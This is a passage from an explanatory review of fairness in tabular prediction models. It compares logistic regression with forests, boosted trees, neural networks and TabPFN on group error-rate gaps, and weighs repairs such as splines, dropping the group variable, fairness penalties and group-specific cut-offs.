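| Heart attack, boosted trees | 0.655 | 0.753 | 0.720 | 0.690 |
| Stroke, regression | 0.714 | 0.727 | 0.685 | 0.698 |
| Stroke, random forest | 0.783 | 0.673 | 0.741 | 0.696 |
| Stroke, boosted trees | 0.773 | 0.645 | 0.718 | 0.702 |

For Black patients, the forest predicted better than the regression by 9 points for heart attacks and 6 for strokes. For white patients, the two models predicted about equally well. The forest therefore turned a small difference in favour of white patients into a larger one in favour of Black patients. The paper's parity score penalises a difference in either direction, so the regression scores as fairer by race for both diseases, although no racial group would be noticeably better off with the regression.

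The results by sex are harder to explain. The forest helped women and slightly hurt men for heart attacks, but did the opposite for strokes, with a 12-point swing in the difference between the sexes. This could be a real interaction, or it could be chance if few patients of one sex had the event in the test data. The table doesn't include the margins of error needed to tell which.

### Pretrained models for tabular data

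Since 2025, researchers have also tested pretrained networks. One of these, TabPFN, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. Its developers train it once on millions of artificial datasets. A user then supplies a table of real cases with known outcomes, and the network uses them to predict new cases without changing its weights. This could help small groups, because the network does not have to learn from a few hundred people what typical curves and interactions look like.

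Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, compared TabPFN with a penalised logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Their group measure for equalized odds is the larger of the differences in true positive rate and FPR, in percentage points below. The first dataset covers 5,000 bank customers and the second 303 heart patients:

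| | Logit | Forest | Small network | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: accuracy | 95% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Bank: gap by education | 58 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Heart: accuracy | 84% | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| Heart: gap by age | 20 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Heart: gap by sex | 12 | 7 | 15 | 6 |

The bank result is much like the one from the national travel survey, with higher accuracy and a far smaller gap. The forest and the small network have the same gap, which suggests that the wrong functional form caused the logit's larger gap and that any model able to learn the right form would have narrowed it.

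The heart results are less trustworthy. A version of TabPFN with extra training reached 99 per cent accuracy, which is implausibly high for 303 patients and 13 inputs. The paper also describes drawing subsets of 500 cases from each dataset, which is possible with 303 patients only if some appear more than once. If copies of the same patient were in both the training and test data, the flexible models could have scored well by memorising cases, as the network may have done in the travel survey.

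With only 500 training cases, the advantage on the bank data disappears. The logit has 94 per cent accuracy and an average gap of 43 points by education and family, while the small network has 98 per cent accuracy and a gap of 59. TabPFN's gap is 49. On census data about incomes, the network is 5 points more accurate than the logit, and both have a gap of 25. TabPFN is 3 points more accurate than the logit, with a gap of 29. On data about law students, the network and TabPFN both have larger gaps than the logit at almost the same accuracy. In samples this small, a few people in a subgroup can move these gaps by many points, so the order of the models in any single dataset means little.

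Liu, Khalil and Goel also simulated a survey that some groups avoid. In the census data, they removed 70 per cent of the women who worked long hours, assuming that such women are less willing to report their income. Accuracy fell and the gap grew for all models, by 12 points for the logit, 7 for the small network and 5 for TabPFN. On two of the other datasets, similar removals reduced the gaps. The researchers conclude that TabPFN's effects on fairness are moderate and inconsistent.

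A broader comparison can be worked out from *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which reports averages over 12 prediction tasks. The paper compares its own fairness-trained model with logistic regression, boosted trees and TabPFN 2.5, a more recent version. One variant of that model has an equal opportunity gap, which is the FNR gap without its sign, that is 31.0 per cent smaller than the logit's and 34.8 per cent smaller than TabPFN's. TabPFN's gap must therefore be 0.690/0.652, or 1.06, times the logit's. The same division for the other measures gives these differences from logistic regression:

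| | Accuracy | FNR gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.5% lower | 2% smaller | 14% smaller |
| TabPFN 2.5 | 1% higher | 6% larger | 8% smaller |

Three other variants give nearly the same ratios. On average, then, one of the best current models for tabular data is slightly more accurate than a logit and has about the same FNR gap. The equalized odds gap also counts false positives, so the modest reductions in it presumably come from more similar FPRs. Averages over 12 tasks can hide large changes in opposite directions, but they don't support the idea that a flexible model normally removes most of a logit's FNR gap.

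### When accuracy and group gaps improve together

Group gaps narrowed where the flexible model was much more accurate than the older one. On the full bank data, the flexible model removed about four fifths of the logit's errors. In the credit panel, it raised the AUC by 5 points overall and by 12 among people on low incomes. Kelley and colleagues' fintech loans showed the same pattern. But the credit panel's baseline was a commercial score, so only the bank data and the fintech loans link the improvement to replacing a logit.

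Where accuracy hardly changed, as in the US stroke data and on average across the 12 tabular tasks, the error gaps hardly changed either. One would expect this if the regressions already had roughly the right functional form or if the inputs limited accuracy. The result also suggests that if a flexible model is barely more accurate than a regression on new people, misspecification is unlikely to explain much of an error gap, although this check could miss a pattern confined to a very small group.

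In mortgage lending, better predictions came with a wider difference in interest rates between groups. In the bank data with 500 training cases, the network was more accurate overall than the logit but had a larger gap between groups. The causes are probably different. The mortgage models were trained on millions of loans, so their wider differences are likely to persist with more data, whereas the small network's gap had reversed when it was trained on the full dataset.

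## Repairing the logit, replacing it or correcting its decisions

When a logit's prediction error differs widely between groups, adding the missing terms may work as well as replacing the logit with a neural network. Other methods keep the functional form and target the gap directly, sometimes by moving errors from one group to another.

| Method | What it can fix | What it costs | What it needs |
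|---|---|---|---|
| Add curves and interactions to the logit | Wrong functional form | More weights to estimate | Enough people in each group |
| Fit a network | Wrong functional form, without choosing terms in advance | Results that vary with training settings | More data, with no leakage |
| Drop the group variable | A group coefficient that pushes decisions too far apart | Mean errors that are no longer zero in each group | A comparison of both versions |
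| Penalise the gap in training | One chosen gap, whatever its cause | Accuracy, and sometimes larger gaps between other groups | Group membership in the training data |
| Set cut-offs by group | One chosen gap, whatever its cause | Accuracy, and unequal treatment of people with equal scores | Group membership of everyone the model predicts |
| Choose among near-equal models | The part of a gap that depends on an arbitrary choice of model | Fitting many models | Separate data to check the choice |

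### Adding the missing terms

Adding a squared term is the simplest way to give a logit a curve, but it forces the curve to be symmetrical. A spline is more flexible. For example, the columns $\max(0,\text{age}-30)$ and $\max(0,\text{age}-65)$ let the effect of age change at 30 and again at 65. A ReLU network uses the same kind of bend, but in a spline the analyst chooses where the bends go. Two bends for each of 20 numerical inputs add 40 weights to the logit.

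The analyst adds interactions by multiplying inputs by the group variable. Multiplying every input by the rural indicator amounts to fitting separate logits for rural and urban residents, so the rural weights depend on rural data alone. This is risky for a small group, as the sleep apnoea data showed.

It is therefore better to start by adding curves shared by all groups, since everyone's data help to estimate them, and to add group interactions only where errors remain. In the example with $y=x^2$, an interaction with the group variable looked important but only made up for part of the missing squared term.

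None of these terms can replace an omitted variable, and the right ones may widen a gap that the wrong form had hidden.

### Telling misspecification from an inherent gap

To find out how much of a gap comes from the logit's functional form, an analyst can compare three models on the same people:

1. Keep one row per person and put all members of a household in the same fold.
2. Fit a plain logit, an enriched logit with splines and a few interactions, and a network, all with the same inputs. Choose penalties and training times using the training data only.
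3. On held-out people, compare the models' loss and accuracy, overall and in each group.
4. In each group, compare predicted and actual shares within bins of the score and within bins of the main inputs. Compute the FNR and FPR at the cut-off in use and at a few others.
5. Repeat everything with, say, 20 different random splits and starting weights, and look at how much the differences between models vary.

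Checking calibration within bins of inputs matters because a model with the wrong functional form can still appear calibrated when checked by score, as the logit with the group variable did in the two-risk population.

The first two patterns below match the linear and quadratic simulations of Zheng and colleagues, except that those had no enriched logit. Real data can produce several others:

| Result on held-out people | Likely explanation | What to do next |
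|---|---|---|
| All three models predict equally well and have the same gap | The gap is inherent in these inputs, or comes from omitted or noisy ones | Look for better inputs |
| The enriched logit and the network both beat the plain logit and agree on the gap | The plain logit is misspecified, and the change in the gap, up or down, is the effect | Use the enriched logit |
| Only the network improves | The enriched logit still lacks a term, or there is leakage | Search for duplicates, then for people on whom the models disagree |
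| The models predict equally well but have different gaps | Many people are close to the cut-off | Report the gap at several cut-offs |
| The flexible models do worse for a small group | Overfitting | Collect more data on that group or remove terms |
| The gap varies more between repetitions than between models | The sample is too small to tell | Draw no conclusion about the form |

These readings are not conclusive. If all three models missed the same pattern, the first row would wrongly suggest an inherent gap.

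Repeated training runs should vary the training settings as well as the random seed. When Zheng and colleagues trained their network with smaller batches, the ride-hailing FNR gap between people with and without a medical condition rose from 4.3 to 11.6 points. The income gap in predicting who can work from home widened from −4.9 to −11.9 points. New starting weights changed both gaps by less than half a point.

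### Dropping the group variable

A logit's group coefficient shifts every member's score by the same amount, but how much this changes a person's probability depends on its starting value. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) give the example of a shift of 0.75, which raises a probability of 0.90 to 0.95 but a probability of 0.50 to 0.68. A coefficient that reflects an average difference between groups can therefore have its largest effect at the cut-off, where it changes decisions.

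They illustrate this with census data from New York, predicting from education and sex whether someone earns at least $50,000:

| Model | Degree men need for a "yes" | Degree women need | Men with a "yes" | Women with a "yes" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with sex | Associate's | Master's | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Boosted trees with sex | Bachelor's | Master's | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |
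| Logit without sex | Bachelor's | Bachelor's | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |

The logit that includes sex overestimates men's chances and underestimates women's near the cut-off. Its gap between men and women is 26.5 points, compared with 17.7 for boosted trees, which can fit differently shaped curves for men and women. About a third of the logit's gap therefore comes from its functional form. Dropping sex as a predictor slightly reverses the gap and lowers accuracy by 0.1 points.

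Höltgen and Oliver repeated the comparison with full sets of inputs on US census data and on Swiss job seekers, for logits and boosted trees. Leaving out sex, race or citizenship reduced the difference in positive predictions by 15 to 80 per cent, while accuracy never fell by more than 1 per cent.

They also used the Swiss data to imitate an Austrian system that would deny costly training to people with less than a 25 per cent chance of finding work. With gender as an input, boosted trees put 8.3 per cent of women and 3.9 per cent of men below that threshold. Without gender, the shares were 6.1 and 4.5 per cent, and the AUC fell only from 0.700 to 0.697. The logit excluded about 2 per cent of each sex with or without gender, so the more flexible model had the larger gap here.

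All these gaps are differences in how often a model predicts "yes", not in error rates. In the New York example, we can still infer whether error rates rise or fall. Removing sex from the logit makes it predict "yes" for more women, so it misses fewer high-earning women but produces more false positives among other women. The opposite happens for men.

Dropping the variable can also hurt the group it is meant to protect, as in the fintech loans that Kelley and colleagues studied. Including sex lowered women's predicted chance of a high income in the New York data, but it can raise their predicted chance of repaying a loan. Höltgen and Oliver therefore recommend testing models with and without the variable, and do not claim that leaving it out is enough to make a model fair.

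### Penalising the gap in training

Zheng and colleagues reduced gaps by adding a penalty to the loss function, adapting a method by Beutel and colleagues. Let $L$ be the usual loss, $\hat p$ the predicted probability and $z$ the group variable. Training then minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L+\lambda\,\bigl|\,\text{Corr}(\hat p,\,z\mid y=q)\,\bigr|$$

The correlation covers only actual positives when $q=1$, which targets the FNR gap, and only actual negatives when $q=0$, which targets the FPR gap. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, which is ordinary training, towards 1.

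They tested the penalty on the rural–urban FNR gap for ride-hailing and on the racial FPR gap for finding travel a financial burden. Gaps are in percentage points:

| Task | Weight $\lambda$ | Logit: gap | Logit: accuracy | Network: gap | Network: accuracy | Network: income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing, by region | 0 | 62.4 | 77.7% | 14.6 | 94.6% | 0.3 |
| | 0.2 | −6.4 | 76.6% | 4.8 | 90.6% | 2.9 |
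| | 0.8 | −6.1 | 75.9% | −0.9 | 77.8% | 28.8 |
| Travel burden, by race | 0 | 35.7 | 64.5% | 7.1 | 85.4% | 10.1 |
| | 0.2 | 0.0 | 63.4% | 2.5 | 74.6% | 23.4 |
| | 0.8 | −0.2 | 62.7% | −1.4 | 63.3% | 45.9 |

The logit's gap nearly disappears while its accuracy falls by about 1 point, although its functional form is as wrong as before. The logit can close the gap mainly by changing the weight on the group variable, which raises all rural scores together. A small gap is therefore no evidence that a model has the right form. The higher rural scores also no longer add up to the actual number of rural users, which is a problem for a planner who sums probabilities.

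The ride-hailing gap overshoots zero because the penalty targets a correlation. When that correlation is zero, actual users have the same average score in both places, but the share of them above the cut-off can still differ.

The penalty reduces accuracy much more for the network than for the logit. A weight of 0.2 lowers the network's accuracy by 4 points for ride-hailing and 11 for travel burden, where the income gap more than doubles. At 0.8, the network is hardly more accurate than the logit. Part of this drop may come from unfinished training, since multiplying the usual loss by 0.2 slows learning unless the step size or the number of passes increases. If the network's original accuracy came from leakage, these figures do not measure how much the penalty would reduce accuracy on new people.

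The results for the Chicago survey were similar. A penalty weight of 0.9 reduced the network's racial FNR gap from 8.7 to 0.1 points but lowered its accuracy from 91.7 to 82.7 per cent. Without a penalty, the plain logit had an accuracy of 81.3 per cent and a gap of only 2.8 points.

Zheng and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for every group variable of interest, but they did not test this. They also leave open how much accuracy a planner should give up, which they regard as a value judgement.

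### Setting cut-offs by group

Hardt and colleagues change only the cut-offs applied to the trained model's scores. To equalise FNRs, the analyst chooses a target rate and finds the cut-off in each group that produces it, then repeats for other targets and keeps the target with the lowest loss. If scores vary continuously, one fixed cut-off per group is enough.

Equalising FPRs as well is harder, because the cut-offs that equalise one rate usually do not equalise the other. The rule may then need two cut-offs within a group and a lottery for people whose scores fall between them. The rule performs only as well as the model does in the group it predicts worst.

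In the two-risk population, there are two ways to equalise the correct model's FNRs:

| | FNR in A | FNR in B | FPR in A | FPR in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 22% | 50% | 39% | 16% | 70% |
| Predict "yes" for 39 of B's 70 low-risk people | 22% | 22% | 39% | 62% | 62% |
| Predict "no" for 21 of A's 60 high-risk people | 50% | 50% | 25% | 16% | 66% |

Minimising mistakes leads to the last row, which helps nobody in B and harms people in A. An analyst who wants to find more of B's positives has to require that explicitly and accept lower accuracy. Either way, the rule has to decide some cases at random here, because there are only two scores.

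Group cut-offs work best on an accurate score. Hardt and colleagues prove that applying them to a model's score adds a loss of at most $2\sqrt2\,d$ compared with the best possible rule that has equal error rates. Here $d$ is the largest difference, at any cut-off and among people with the same group and outcome, between the share whose model score is above the cut-off and the share whose true risk is above it. An analyst should therefore repair a misspecified logit before adjusting its cut-offs.

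Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this advice on 11,000 models and six datasets. They compared logits, networks, random forests and boosted trees, with and without methods that change the data or the training to reduce group gaps. Such comparisons are often unfair because the methods start from models of different quality. They therefore reset every model's cut-offs to maximise accuracy, which shows how good its underlying scores are. They then adjusted the cut-offs of the most accurate model to allow gaps of various sizes.

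This matched or beat every other method at every size of gap. The most accurate model on each of the five census datasets used boosted trees. On the income and health insurance coverage datasets, no method based on logistic regression came near the best combinations of accuracy and small gaps. The study did not include the correlation penalty, and it describes no curves or interactions added to the logits.

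*Deep learning-based travel choice prediction with provable and adaptable fairness guarantees* (Chen, Xu and Peeta, 2025) combines a deep network with group cut-offs and a statistical test. The cut-offs must keep differences in accuracy between groups within a limit that the test enforces. Finding the best cut-offs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so the paper presents both an exact method and a quick approximation. According to Drexel University's *Ethical AI Aims to Make Transportation Planning Work for Every Community*, the method substantially reduced group differences in accuracy, precision and recall on the National Household Travel Survey.

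The value of such a guarantee depends on the test. If the test only checks whether the data contradict equal accuracy, small groups pass too easily. In a group of 70 people with an error rate of 30 per cent, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In an interview in Drexel News Blog's *Making Sure the AI Guiding Transportation Planning Doesn't Leave Some Riders Stranded* (2025), Chen said that no agency had formally adopted the method and that many still relied on traditional econometric models.

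### Objections to group cut-offs

Group cut-offs require knowing the group of everyone the model makes predictions about, and *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the standard method assumes this information is correct. Group cut-offs also treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

In the United States, this could count as disparate treatment, which concerns decisions that use group membership. A single cut-off can instead raise the problem of disparate impact, which concerns unequal results. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, explain that in credit, housing and employment, a company must justify unequal results as a business necessity, and can still be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. They report that legal scholars disagree about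 how far a company may use group membership to reduce disparities. The federal transport rules that Zheng and colleagues cite prohibit discrimination by race, colour or national origin, but not by rural residence.

One reply is that a logit with a group variable already treats people differently by group when their other inputs are the same. A group coefficient of 0.75 produces the same decisions as removing it and using a cut-off of 0.32 for that group and 0.5 for the other. Anyone who objects to group cut-offs in principle should therefore object to the coefficient too, although a court might treat the two differently.

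The moral objection is that equal rates for groups do not give individuals equal chances (*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds*, 2023). In the two-risk population, 21 people in A would get a "no" while others with the same risk get a "yes".

Hardt and colleagues concede that their criterion does not establish when a correction is appropriate. They construct two examples in which a lender's scores have unequal error rates by race. The first lender uses only wealth, which determines the chance of repayment but differs by race. Equalising its error rates means marking down applicants from the wealthier group, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". The second lender has a financial measure that would give equal error rates on its own, but it also uses race to improve prediction. Equalising its error rates means removing race from the score. Scores, race and outcomes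 have the same joint distribution in both examples, so no test based on those three can distinguish them.

They defend the method by arguing that it gives the lender a reason to collect better data, because under equal error rates, poor prediction for one group lowers the lender's profits instead of only harming that group. This argument is persuasive when better data exist and the lender can afford them, but weaker for a public agency with a fixed survey. Such an agency may not need cut-offs at all if it can plan from the sum of the probabilities.

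### Choosing among models of near-equal accuracy

Changing a prediction close to the cut-off reduces expected accuracy only slightly. If someone's true risk is $p$, switching from the better answer to the worse one adds $|2p-1|$ expected mistakes, which is only 0.04 at a risk of 0.52. Many sets of predictions are therefore almost equally accurate, and some have much smaller group gaps than others.

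Dai and colleagues looked for the fairest of these sets in three datasets. On German credit data and US hospital data, they could eliminate the difference in positive predictions while losing less than half a point of accuracy. On census data about incomes, they lost slightly more than 2 points. Sets drawn at random from those within the same accuracy limit had much larger differences, so an analyst who selects only for accuracy is unlikely to find the fairest one.

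The best solution their search finds switches the least certain "yes" predictions in one group and the least certain "no" predictions in the other. This is the same as setting a separate cut-off for each group, and it does not produce a new functional form. In the credit data, eliminating the gap this way changed the predictions for 11.6 per cent of women but only 3.3 per cent of men.

Dai and colleagues also sampled 1,000 ordinary logits with different penalties and fitting methods to see how many came close to the best possible accuracy. The answer depended on how they estimated the true risks. When they used boosted trees, none of the logits came within 2 points of the best on the credit or hospital data. They suggest that the logits could not fit the more complex relationships that the trees had learned.

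Their own accuracy figures support this for only one of the two datasets:

| | Logit | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 73.7% | 69.4% |
| Hospital stays | 86.2% | 88.8% |
| Census incomes | 84.4% | 84.3% |

On the credit data, the logit predicted actual outcomes better than the trees did, so the gap between their estimates is better evidence of the trees' errors than of the logit's. The trees probably overfitted because there were only 1,000 borrowers. The hospital data cover 184,308 people, so the trees' advantage on those data is good evidence that the logit misses a curve or an interaction.

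An analyst choosing between a logit and a network should first check that the two are about equally accurate on new people. If they are, the one with the smaller gap is a reasonable choice, but the analyst should measure its gap again on data not used for the selection, because the smallest of 40 estimated gaps is likely to be small partly by chance.
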